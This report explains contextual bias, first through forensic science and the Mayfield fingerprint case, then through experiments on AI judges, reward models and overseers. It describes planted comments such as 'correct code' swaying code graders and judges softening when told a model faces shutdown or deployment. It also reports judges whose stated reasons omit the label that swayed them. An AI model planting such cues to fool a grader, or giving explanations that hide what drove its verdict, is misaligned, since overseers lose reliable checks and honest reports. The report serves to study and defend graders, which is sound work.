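# Shielding AI evaluators and graders from task-irrelevant information

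## How forensic science came to shield its examiners

Shielding an evaluator means giving it the information it needs to answer a question and withholding other information that could sway the answer. Forensic laboratories worked out many of the methods. Their examiners often decide by eye whether two fingerprints, bullets or handwriting samples share a source, and the related police files also contain confessions, criminal records and colleagues' opinions. Developers of AI systems now have a similar problem. They use AI models to grade other models' answers, supply scores for training and approve the actions of AI agents, and the text these models receive can include irrelevant material. Forensic laboratories have dealt with the problem for longer, and one of their best documented errors is the FBI's identification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004.

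### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004 terrorists detonated bombs on several commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people and injuring more than 1,400. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through INTERPOL. On 19 March the FBI Laboratory concluded that one of the prints came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. One examiner made the identification, a second verified it, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI learned on 13 April that the Spanish laboratory had compared the same prints and got a negative result, and sent an examiner to Madrid to explain its reasoning. On 6 May it arrested Mayfield as a material witness. An independent, court-appointed expert also attributed the print to him. Spanish police then identified the real source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. This chronology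 comes from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) identifies four ways bias could have entered the identification of Mayfield: the database search that produced his name, the side-by-side comparison of the prints, knowledge about him, and the verifiers' knowledge of the first conclusion. The official findings support some of these much better than others.

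The FBI started without a suspect. An automated search of its criminal file returned 20 candidate prints, and an examiner named Green compared them with the print from the bag. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's chapter on causes, *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, explains that a search through millions of prints looks for the closest ones, so it will find the true source if that person is on file, but also the strangers most likely to fool an examiner. Ten features of the Madrid print agreed in location, direction and ridge count with both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, and the investigators knew of no published example of different fingers sharing more than eight or nine. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated errors told them he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of them from computer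 searches. Part of this risk has little to do with psychology, because even an unbiased examiner would see more very similar prints from different people this way.

The evidence of bias is clearest in Green's comparison, because a record of his earlier reading survives. He had marked seven features of the Madrid print for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's print. With the two prints side by side, he changed the type or position of five of the seven, which brought them closer to Mayfield's. Daoud's prints later showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of those five. He went on to chart 15 matching features, five of which correspond to nothing on Daoud's finger. The investigators called this circular reasoning, because Green was using Mayfield's print to decide what the blurred Madrid print contained. He told them that when he compared prints he did not consider how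 he had originally marked them. No FBI rule required him to record his first analysis or explain a change.

The third route needs a correction, because what the examiners knew about Mayfield did not cause the original error. Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that the examiners knew he was on an FBI "watch list". According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the identification records open to them on 19 March gave only his name, his arrest record and the fact that he had once been fingerprinted at a military installation. They did not mention his religion. By the time the Spanish result arrived, the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim, that he had been the attorney for a convicted terrorist and that he was associated with other people under investigation. The unit chief admitted that if the print had been matched to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a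 harmless figure from American advertising, the laboratory might have revisited the identification with more scepticism. The investigators concluded that these facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own infallibility.

Verification is the hardest of the four to judge. An international panel that the FBI convened in June 2004 called the second and third examinations "tainted" by knowledge of the first. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to say so. The verifier had declined an interview and left no notes, a colleague reported that the verifier had insisted on waiting for the original inked prints, and the court's expert made the same mistake without pressure from FBI colleagues. The expert's mistake is weaker evidence than it looks, because he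 still knew the FBI's answer. The expert, Kenneth Moses, later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The unit chief admitted that his high regard for the first two examiners had biased his own review. He also said that since 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, in a unit that had completed thousands of identifications. One would expect that record if first examiners almost never err, but also if verifiers almost never object.

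### Contextual bias and its sources

The problem is called contextual bias, a systematic change in a judgment caused by task-irrelevant information. Information is task-irrelevant if it does not help to answer the question in front of the examiner, whatever it suggests about the right answer. A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, and a detective is right to weigh it, but it doesn't show whether the ridges agree. If an examiner lets it tip a doubtful comparison, the court in effect counts the confession twice, once on its own and again as part of the fingerprint evidence. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) warn against this double counting in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, and add that an examiner who reaches the right answer this way has contributed no expertise to it.

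Bias is systematic, meaning that it pushes verdicts towards whatever the context suggests. Ordinary inconsistency, which scatters verdicts in both directions, is common. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, sort potentially biasing information into five levels according to how it reaches the examiner:

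1. **Trace evidence**, the material from the crime scene itself. A handwriting expert who studies the shapes of letters in a threatening note cannot help reading the threat.
2. **Reference samples**, the known material for comparison. Mayfield's print, lying next to the blurred one, belongs here.
3. **Case information**, such as a confession, an alibi or a criminal record.
4. **Expectations from past cases.** Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, gives the example of a pathologist who has seen more homicide findings when a child died in the care of the mother's boyfriend than in the care of a relative, and who may lean the same way on identical medical facts.
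5. **Organisation and culture.** Experts in adversarial legal systems tend to reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them.

The levels matter because they call for different remedies. A laboratory can withhold a confession from a fingerprint examiner without impairing the comparison. It cannot withhold the suspect's print, because the examiner would have nothing to compare, and it cannot remove the words from a handwriting sample. Expectations are even harder to control, because the examiner brings them to every case. Dror has since expanded the scheme to eight sources of bias, which also include training, personal history and how human cognition works in general, but the five levels cover the influences a laboratory can do much to control.

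Case information has drawn the most research, and examiners see a lot of it. Dror reports that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history in over 40% of cases, although their job is only to compare two prints.

### Experiments on human examiners

The Mayfield case is a single error, which investigators reconstructed after everyone knew the answer. Showing that context changes judgments requires holding the evidence fixed and varying the context. Itiel Dror and David Charlton did this in 2006 by giving fingerprint examiners prints that the same examiners had judged before, this time telling them that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. Each examiner served as their own control, so differences in skill between examiners cannot explain the changes. Some of the reversals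 would probably have happened without the added context, given the 10% rate of spontaneous inconsistency, but that rate comes from a different experiment and cannot simply be subtracted from the 17%.

In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian found that analysts formed different opinions of the same DNA mixture, a sample containing material from several people, depending on whether they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain. DNA has a reputation as the most objective kind of forensic evidence, but with a mixture the analyst has to judge which signals belong together. In 2012, Dror and other colleagues ran database searches for unknown fingerprints and shuffled the list of candidates before examiners saw it. Examiners spent more time on the print at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Stewart and Kukucka call this automation bias, an excessive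 reliance on a machine's output. It suggests that the Mayfield search carried a psychological risk as well as the arithmetical one.

Cooper and Meterko (2019), in *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*, systematically searched the literature and found 29 studies in 14 disciplines. They judged two too flawed to provide useful evidence. Twenty-two of the studies analyzed only people in the field (working examiners in 17, trainees in two, and examiners together with students in three). Cooper and Meterko found support for three influences on analysts' conclusions: information about the suspect or the crime scenario (nine studies), the way the laboratory presents comparison samples (four), and knowledge of an earlier conclusion (four). Both reviewers worked at the Innocence Project, which campaigns for wrongly convicted people and so has a stake in the subject. The count of 14 disciplines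 makes the research look broader than it is, because 11 of the studies concern fingerprints and each of the other 13 disciplines has between one and three.

The more recent experiments are larger, but their participants are members of the public. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people recruited online to act as facial examiners. Each saw a surveillance image of a robber next to three faces that a recognition program had supposedly picked out, rated how similar each face looked to the robber, and then chose one of them or none. In one task each face came with a short piece of biographical information, and in the other with a confidence score from the program. The experimenters assigned the biographies and scores at random. The people shown in the three faces were all presumably innocent, so choosing any of them was an error.

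| Information attached at random | Mean similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Already in prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| Program's confidence score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Program's confidence score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Program's confidence score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

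A criminal record roughly doubled a man's chance of being chosen, though the effect of the three biographies on similarity ratings just missed statistical significance. The confidence scores clearly affected the ratings but had no effect on the choices. The experiment cannot show that stories bias decisions more than numbers do, because the biography task used only Black faces, the score task used only white ones, and most participants were white. Participants were also inattentive, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had just seen. That may be why the man who was in prison at the time of the crime did not benefit from his alibi.

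Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested something closer to verification. Their 195 participants watched short videos of a person walking down a corridor and then judged whether a photograph showed the same person. Before most of the photographs, they were told that a "super-recognizer", someone exceptionally good at recognizing faces, had already declared a match or a non-match. When the photograph did show the same person, participants averaged 4.94 correct answers in six trials when told nothing and 4.53 after a false "no match". When it showed someone else, a false "match" did not significantly lower their score compared with being told nothing, while a correct "no match" raised it from 4.72 to 5.00.

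These results bear on a common objection in the literature that context may help. A summary of research at the Open University's *CSI* argues that bias does not necessarily produce errors and that it is premature to remove context from forensic analysis. Its criticisms of method are fair. Some studies had very small samples, some had no control group, and some never measured accuracy, so the changed verdicts in them might have been better ones. True statements also helped Curley's participants. If first examiners are usually right, a verifier who simply follows them will usually be right too. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for verification, because its purpose is to catch the first examiner's errors, which a verifier who simply follows will miss.

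It seems likely that irrelevant information affects examiners more in hard cases, but the evidence is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka cite experiments in which it had more influence on difficult fingerprints than on easy ones, on distorted bitemarks than on pristine ones, and on inconclusive polygraph charts than on conclusive ones. The intuitive explanation is that examiners rely more on context when the evidence is weak. Curley and colleagues expected the same pattern and tested it by varying the resolution of their videos. False statements reduced accuracy somewhat more with the poor videos, but the difference was not statistically significant. If ambiguity does matter, an experiment's average effect depends as much on how many hard cases it included as on the examiners, and a figure like 17% cannot be applied to ordinary casework.

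Results from novices may not apply to professionals. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested fingerprint specialists and found a contextual bias effect in the laypeople who did the same task. Professional facial examiners tend to be more cautious than novices, which would give them some protection. But van den Eeden and colleagues found in 2019 that biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates equally at a mock crime scene. Dror argues that experience can even increase bias, because experts rely more on expectation and selective attention. The evidence for that claim is thin, but there is reasonable support for the weaker claim that experience gives no immunity, including the Mayfield case, where the examiners were experienced.

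Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*. Most thought that they were immune to bias or could overcome it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. Dror counts the belief in willpower as a common fallacy, because bias mostly works outside awareness and trying to suppress it can make it stronger. This is the main argument for changing what examiners see instead of just warning them to be careful.

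Five tools came out of this work:

- A **case manager** reads the whole file and passes on to the examiner only what the examination needs.
- **Linear sequential unmasking** (LSU) has the examiner record an analysis of the crime-scene evidence before seeing relevant but potentially biasing material, with limits on later changes.
- An **evidence line-up** mixes the suspect's sample with samples that the laboratory knows do not match.
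- **Blind verification** gives the evidence to a second examiner who does not know the first conclusion.
- A **blind proficiency test** slips a made-up case with a known answer into the ordinary workload, so that the examiner treats it like any other.

### AI models as graders

Dror also lists as a fallacy the belief that handing the judgment to a machine solves the problem, because software can carry biases of its own. Many of the machines now used as judges read ordinary text, so a developer can give them the same kinds of irrelevant information that a fingerprint examiner finds in a police file.

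In this report, a grader is any AI model that judges the work of a model or a person. There are three main kinds. An **LLM judge** is a language model prompted to score, compare or classify outputs, for example to pick the better of two answers. A **reward model** gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to select among its answers. An **overseer** monitors an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks such as running programs or sending messages) and allows, blocks or flags its actions.

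What a language model can take into account about a particular case depends on its **context window**, all the text it receives for one call and therefore everything it can read when it answers. Suppose a company wants to know whether a summary is faithful to a news article. It sends an LLM judge the article, the summary and this instruction:

> Score the summary from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the article. Our newest model wrote the summary. A previous reviewer gave it a 9. If it scores below 6, we will have to delay the launch.

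The first sentence sets the task, and the judge needs both texts to carry it out. The article is the source material that the answer was supposed to respect. The other three sentences are task-irrelevant. The writer's name is like a suspect's biography, the earlier score puts the judge in the position of the FBI's verifier, and the launch date is like pressure from the organisation. None of these affects how faithful the summary is, although the name and the earlier score may well be good predictors of it, just as a confession is a good predictor of guilt.

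In one respect, such a judge is easier to shield than a person. A fingerprint examiner who hears about the confession from a detective cannot forget it. If the company deletes the three sentences and starts a new call, the judge no longer sees that information, unless it also appears elsewhere in the context window. However, deletion does not remove what the model learned in training. If the model has learned to expect good work from a certain kind of writer and can recognize that kind of writer from the summary's style, it can apply that expectation without any label in the prompt, much as the pathologist brings old cases to a new one.

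## How far irrelevant context moves AI graders

The company with the news summaries could test whether its three extra sentences matter the way Dror and Charlton tested fingerprint examiners, by having the judge grade the same summaries with and without the sentences. The systematic difference between the two sets of verdicts is the **verdict shift**.

Several groups have run such experiments since 2025. They found that irrelevant context changed anywhere from none to most of a judge's verdicts, depending on the kind of context, the task and the model.

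### Labels about the author

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of labels. Six LLM judges had to pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Below the texts, the prompt labelled each one with an invented fact, such as that a human wrote it. The judges then saw the same pairs with the labels swapped.

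*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, in which GPT-4o chose between two factual answers in each of 100 pairs. It chose the first answer in 72 pairs when the first was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and in 42 pairs when the dates were swapped. The shift is the difference, 30 points. Subtracting removes the judge's general preference for whichever answer comes first. Both papers define the measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but the calculation gives a net figure, which is flips towards the favoured label minus flips away from it. GPT-4o therefore changed at least 30 of its verdicts.

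The six judges' shifts on the story pairs, in points, were:

| Judge | "2025" over "1950" | "Human" over "LLM" | "Educated" over "uneducated" | Reasons that mention the label (highest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
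| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Some of these effects are very large, and others are small enough to be noise. Qwen3 reversed its choice in at least 74 of 100 pairs when the words "educated" and "uneducated" were swapped. Labels for the author's gender moved the judges by at most six points, in no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of how much any change of wording can do in a sample of 100 pairs. On the factual questions, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama favoured the "human" label by only six or seven points, hardly more than the gender labels produced, although all four judges leaned the same way.

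The judges may reasonably have treated the labels as information they were meant to use, since the prompt supplied them without explaining their purpose. The experiment can't distinguish this from bias. This explanation is somewhat plausible for the factual questions, because a 1950 answer to a scientific question is more likely to be out of date. It is much less plausible for the stories, where a date is almost no evidence of which is better written. For someone who has to rely on the verdict, the explanation matters less than the result, because bias and this alternative both lead to the same double counting as with a confession.

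Programs make a cleaner test, because each one either does what the task requires or doesn't. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each of 200 beginners' programming problems in each of five languages, removed all comments and then added new ones. Comments have no effect on what a program does. Strictly speaking they are part of the graded text, so here the person who submits the work can plant the biasing information. These are the results for two of the judges on Python programs:

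| Comment added | GPT-4o: correct programs accepted | GPT-4o: wrong programs rejected | Llama 3.1 70B: correct programs accepted | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 83.5% |
| An expert wrote this | 84.6% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 83.5% |
| A beginner wrote this | 79.6% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 84.9% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
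| A false description of the task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 24.5% | 93.0% |

The claim to expertise had very little effect. An admission of inexperience affected GPT-4o more, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more still. Claude accepted 67.2% of correct JavaScript programs without a comment, but 48.4% when a comment said a beginner had written them. A comment that said only "correct code" raised acceptance more than any other. It slightly improved Llama's overall accuracy on Python, because Llama rejected half of the correct programs without it. But it also made Llama accept many more incorrect programs, which average accuracy alone would not show.

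False descriptions affected the larger models, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, more than their smaller versions. Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before giving a verdict. This reduced the influence of the comments, but average accuracy on programs without comments fell from 71.6% to 66.75%.

An author's stated nationality can also change a model's ratings, at least on political questions. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once without a source and nine times with different sources, for 192,000 ratings in all. Without a source, average agreement was generally above 90%. When the source was "a person from China", all four models agreed less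 on average. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek and 14.2 for xAI's Grok 2, but changed by only 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese source.

Even a filename can serve as a label. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small, persistent preference for texts whose filenames pointed to a human author over those whose filenames pointed to an LLM, though larger shifts specific to particular combinations of text, label and judge partly hid it. Texts whose filenames named no author often did worse than either. The absence of a label may therefore affect the score, which would make an unlabelled text a poor neutral baseline.

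### Example verdicts

Developers often put a few example answers in a judge's prompt, each with the verdict it should receive. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt (2026)* tested the effect of making most of these verdicts acceptances or most of them rejections. In each case, the judge had to accept or reject the same answers to questions about videos. Mostly acceptances in the examples raised the answers' measured accuracy by 26.8 points on the NExT-QA benchmark and 15.6 points on MSVD-QA. The same imbalance towards rejection left the judge close to the human consensus.

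This resembles the way a pathologist's past cases influence the next diagnosis, except that here the developer supplied the cases. Because of the asymmetry, a careless choice of examples can make a model look much better than it is but is unlikely to make it look worse. The result applies to yes-or-no verdicts, and judges that give scores or compare two answers may behave differently. Showing a judge an earlier score for the same answer is a separate problem that belongs with verification.

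### Stated consequences

The company's prompt ended with a statement that a low score would delay the launch. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested statements of this kind on 1,520 responses to prompts from three benchmarks. HarmBench and WildGuard contain requests for harmful material, and MT-Bench contains ordinary questions. The responses were good answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals, or openly harmful ones. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) classified every response as safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Of the other three, one added that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with high scores would be deployed to millions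 of users.

In the headline result, DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of the subtly harmful answers to HarmBench prompts unsafe under the plain judging prompt, but only 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment. In a group of 150 answers, that is a drop from about 50 to 35. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, since a mistake would reach more people.

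This was the largest drop on the two safety benchmarks, so it says little about the typical effect. For that, Gupta and colleagues divided the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence. They report that 58 cells showed leniency, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times if each cell were equally likely to go either way. But they counted cells with no change as lenient. A recount from their detailed results, with the MT-Bench cells added, gives a different picture:

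| Benchmark | Fewer "unsafe" verdicts | No change | More "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| MT-Bench | 13 | 3 | 14 |

The first two rows contain 46 softer cells, 10 unchanged and 16 harsher. A split of 46 to 16 would be very unlikely by chance if the cells were independent, but they aren't, because all three consequences are compared with the same baseline verdicts on the same answers. If a judge happened to be a little strict in its baseline run, three cells would come out softer together. DeepSeek-R1 ran with some randomness in its output, which makes this more likely.

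The leniency is also concentrated in one benchmark. On WildGuard, 10 of the 16 softer cells come from DeepSeek-V3. On MT-Bench, the judges became harsher towards refusals. DeepSeek-V3 called 55.0% of them unsafe under the plain prompt and 66.3% when low scores meant shutdown. The average effect is uncertain too. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency, but the cells for the two safety benchmarks average between 0.3 and 2.6 points, depending on the judge and the consequence.

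The experiment also lacked a control prompt with extra text of similar length and tone but no mention of consequences. The plain system prompt was a single sentence telling the judge that it was a helpful assistant, and the other three added a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". The shift in verdicts might therefore come from the extra text or the talk of safety monitoring, rather than from the stated consequences. That would explain why the promise of deployment and the threat of shutdown pushed verdicts the same way.

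These prompts probably made the three judges a few points more lenient on HarmBench. The experiment is much weaker evidence that judges in general are more lenient toward a model when its future is at stake. Leniency was also sometimes correct. Qwen wrongly called 10.0% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe under the plain prompt and only 7.3% under each of the others.

### Where graders resisted

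The clearest case of an AI model ignoring irrelevant information that swayed people comes from a study of legal judging. In an earlier experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated war-crimes appeal. Some judges were told that the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others that he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character was irrelevant to the legal question, which was whether aiding a crime requires help aimed specifically at that crime. But the judges were an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant.

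Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o 100 times. Its decisions followed the precedent in the file, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. Law students in a follow-up experiment had behaved the same way. Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o judged better than professional judges, because that would imply that students do too, and because they think judges are sometimes right to depart from rules. That argument is weaker for most AI graders, whose developers want an answer to one narrow question.

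The result is less reassuring than it looks. When the precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, which left almost no room for an effect of sympathy to show. Newer models with longer context windows could read the complete file, and the defendant's character had an effect in four of their eight runs, once in the opposite direction to its effect on human judges. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the study, showed no effect in either of its two runs. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents, but they also say the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received word for word.

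GPT-4o's resistance also depended on the role it was given. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it agreed with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant significantly more often. They say this brought it closer to the human judges, but those judges had tended to do the opposite.

Other legal tests gave mixed results. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) varied the prestige of people and companies in invented cases. Changing an expert witness's university from Yale to Ohio State raised the models' rating of the likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in an earlier study of people. But all five models awarded about 1.6 to 3 times as much in damages against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one. These comparisons are only suggestive,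 because each condition had ten valid runs and the human figures came from other experiments.

### What seems to make the difference

Irrelevant context probably moves AI graders more when the case is ambiguous, as it seems to with fingerprint examiners. In the consequences experiment, unsafe verdicts dropped most on answers that a reasonable judge could classify either way. Verdicts on refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, but the judges called so few refusals unsafe that there was little room for a drop. The appeal was less ambiguous because GPT-4o had a clear precedent to follow.

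Subjective tasks also appear riskier overall. Marioriyad and colleagues report an average shift of 23 points on stories and 18 on factual questions. But for five of the six judges, date labels had more effect on the factual questions. These labels moved GPT-4o by 30 points on factual questions and 16 on stories, and Llama by 37 and 14. A date is better evidence of a scientific explanation's accuracy than of a story's quality, so a label's influence may depend partly on how informative it seems for the task.

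Some labels seem to have little effect only because the experiment is too small to detect it. In the pairs with author labels, neither gender nor ethnicity produced a clear pattern. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used between 1,336 and 2,500 cases per task and found effects of about three to five percentage points in hiring decisions, mostly in favour of women and of applicants with names associated with Black Americans. An effect of that size would matter to a company that screens thousands of applicants, but a sample of 100 pairs could easily miss it.

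How far irrelevant context moves a grade depends heavily on the model, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that newer or larger models are safer. Most of the judges in these experiments were already old by the end of 2026. In one encouraging test, Anthropic told its models that a transcript they were grading came from Claude. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety), this changed the scores given by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of ten. The smaller Haiku 4.5 favoured Claude more clearly, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

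That covers one label and one company's models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges (2026)* covers ten models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports bias in both directions when labels attribute a text to the judge itself or to another author. The most recent of these models date from April 2026 and are the newest known judges in any of the experiments. There appear to be no published tests on the leading models of late 2026, so we can't assume they would show either the large shifts seen in Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o or the small ones seen in Opus 4.6.

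### Why a grader's reasons do not reveal the influence

Reading a judge's explanations is an unreliable way to detect bias. On the story pairs, the explanations almost never mentioned the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points depending on the date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. In *The Silent Judge*, no explanation from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any condition.

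The prompt's format explains part of this. The judge had to name the better response and then briefly explain why it was better. A language model writes its output in order, so the stated reason could not have contributed to the choice. The request also invited comments on the quality of the text, and any two stories have enough real differences to justify either choice.

Reasoning that comes before the decision can have the same problem. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation looks sensible until the two are compared. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage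 points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

Gupta and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind. They searched 4,560 passages of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for words that would show awareness of the consequences, and found none. The search seems likely to have failed in some way, because its terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which a model discussing dangerous chemicals would be expected to use occasionally, whether or not it was thinking about retraining. Even a working search would miss paraphrases, so this finding adds little to the evidence from the label experiments.

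Graders sometimes cite the irrelevant information that influenced them. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The reason it gave was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. On factual questions, the date label appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and 57% of Qwen3's, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Arcuschin and colleagues left many other influential factors off their list of hidden biases because the models had cited them.

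A mention doesn't prove influence either. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but the label produced a net shift of only three points.

People's explanations have the same weakness. None of the federal judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and most of the forensic examiners in Kukucka and colleagues' survey trusted themselves to resist bias. They may all have been sincere, because people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments. It is an open question whether language models have comparable access, but a developer doesn't have to settle it. The model produces its explanation from the same prompt as its verdict, including the label. If the explanation mentions the label, the developer has good reason to investigate, but even if it doesn't, the developer still needs a second verdict on the same work with the label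 changed or removed.

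## Deciding what the grader has to see

Before shielding a grader, a developer has to decide what the grader needs to see. This was easy for the company with the news summaries, because a launch date has no bearing on whether a summary is faithful. An editor's summary of the same article is harder to classify, because it looks helpful and many developers would include it. Forensic laboratories have had to sort both kinds of information, and since 2015 they have had an official definition to work with.

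### What counts as relevant

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US federal advisory body, defined task-relevant information in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015). Under its definition, information is task-relevant only if an examiner needs it to draw a conclusion about a proposition, such as the claim that the suspect left the print, by correctly applying an accepted method to the physical evidence designated for that examination.

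A confession fails this test, because it supports the proposition without any examination of the prints. The Commission also excluded a DNA match from the same scene, and even the fact that another fingerprint examiner had matched the suspect to a print on a different object there. Someone who touched one object may well have touched others, but the examiner's job is to compare ridges, not to reason about the suspect's movements.

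Some background information is relevant. A curved surface can distort a print, so an examiner has to know about the surface to judge whether a difference between two prints matters. Relevance also depends on the task. Witness statements help an investigator decide what to collect from a crime scene, but they are irrelevant to an examiner comparing prints.

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, sets out the formal version. Let E stand for the features that the examiner observes in the two prints, H for the hypothesis that they share a source, and A for the alternative that they don't. The examiner has to judge p(E|H), the probability of seeing those features if H is true, and p(E|A), their probability if A is true. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the prints support H. A piece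 of context C is irrelevant if it changes neither probability:

p(E|H, C) = p(E|H) and p(E|A, C) = p(E|A)

A confession meets both conditions. If the suspect left the print, the two prints should look alike whether or not he confessed. The confession raises only the probability of H. The curved surface fails the first condition, because it makes some differences likely even between prints of the same finger.

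Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, say the gold standard in forensic science is for experts to use only task-relevant information. They support this rule but argue that its purely probabilistic version needs revision, because in some causal arrangements it doesn't prevent the court from counting the same fact twice.

### Disagreement in practice

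Forensic analysts often disagree about what information they need. In *What do Forensic Analysts Consider Relevant to their Decision Making?* (2019), Gardner, Kelley and colleagues asked 183 analysts from four disciplines to classify 16 kinds of information as essential, irrelevant, or something they would review if it was available. This produced 64 ratings, one for each kind of information in each discipline. The analysts were unanimous on three ratings and directly contradicted each other on 45. But more than 75% of them agreed on 36 ratings, so at least 17 of the contradictory ones had a large majority on one side.

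Outside crime scene investigation, most analysts called personal information about suspects and victims irrelevant. But Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) found in *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?* that about one in six evidence submission forms asked for information with a high potential for bias and no discernible relevance to comparing fingerprints.

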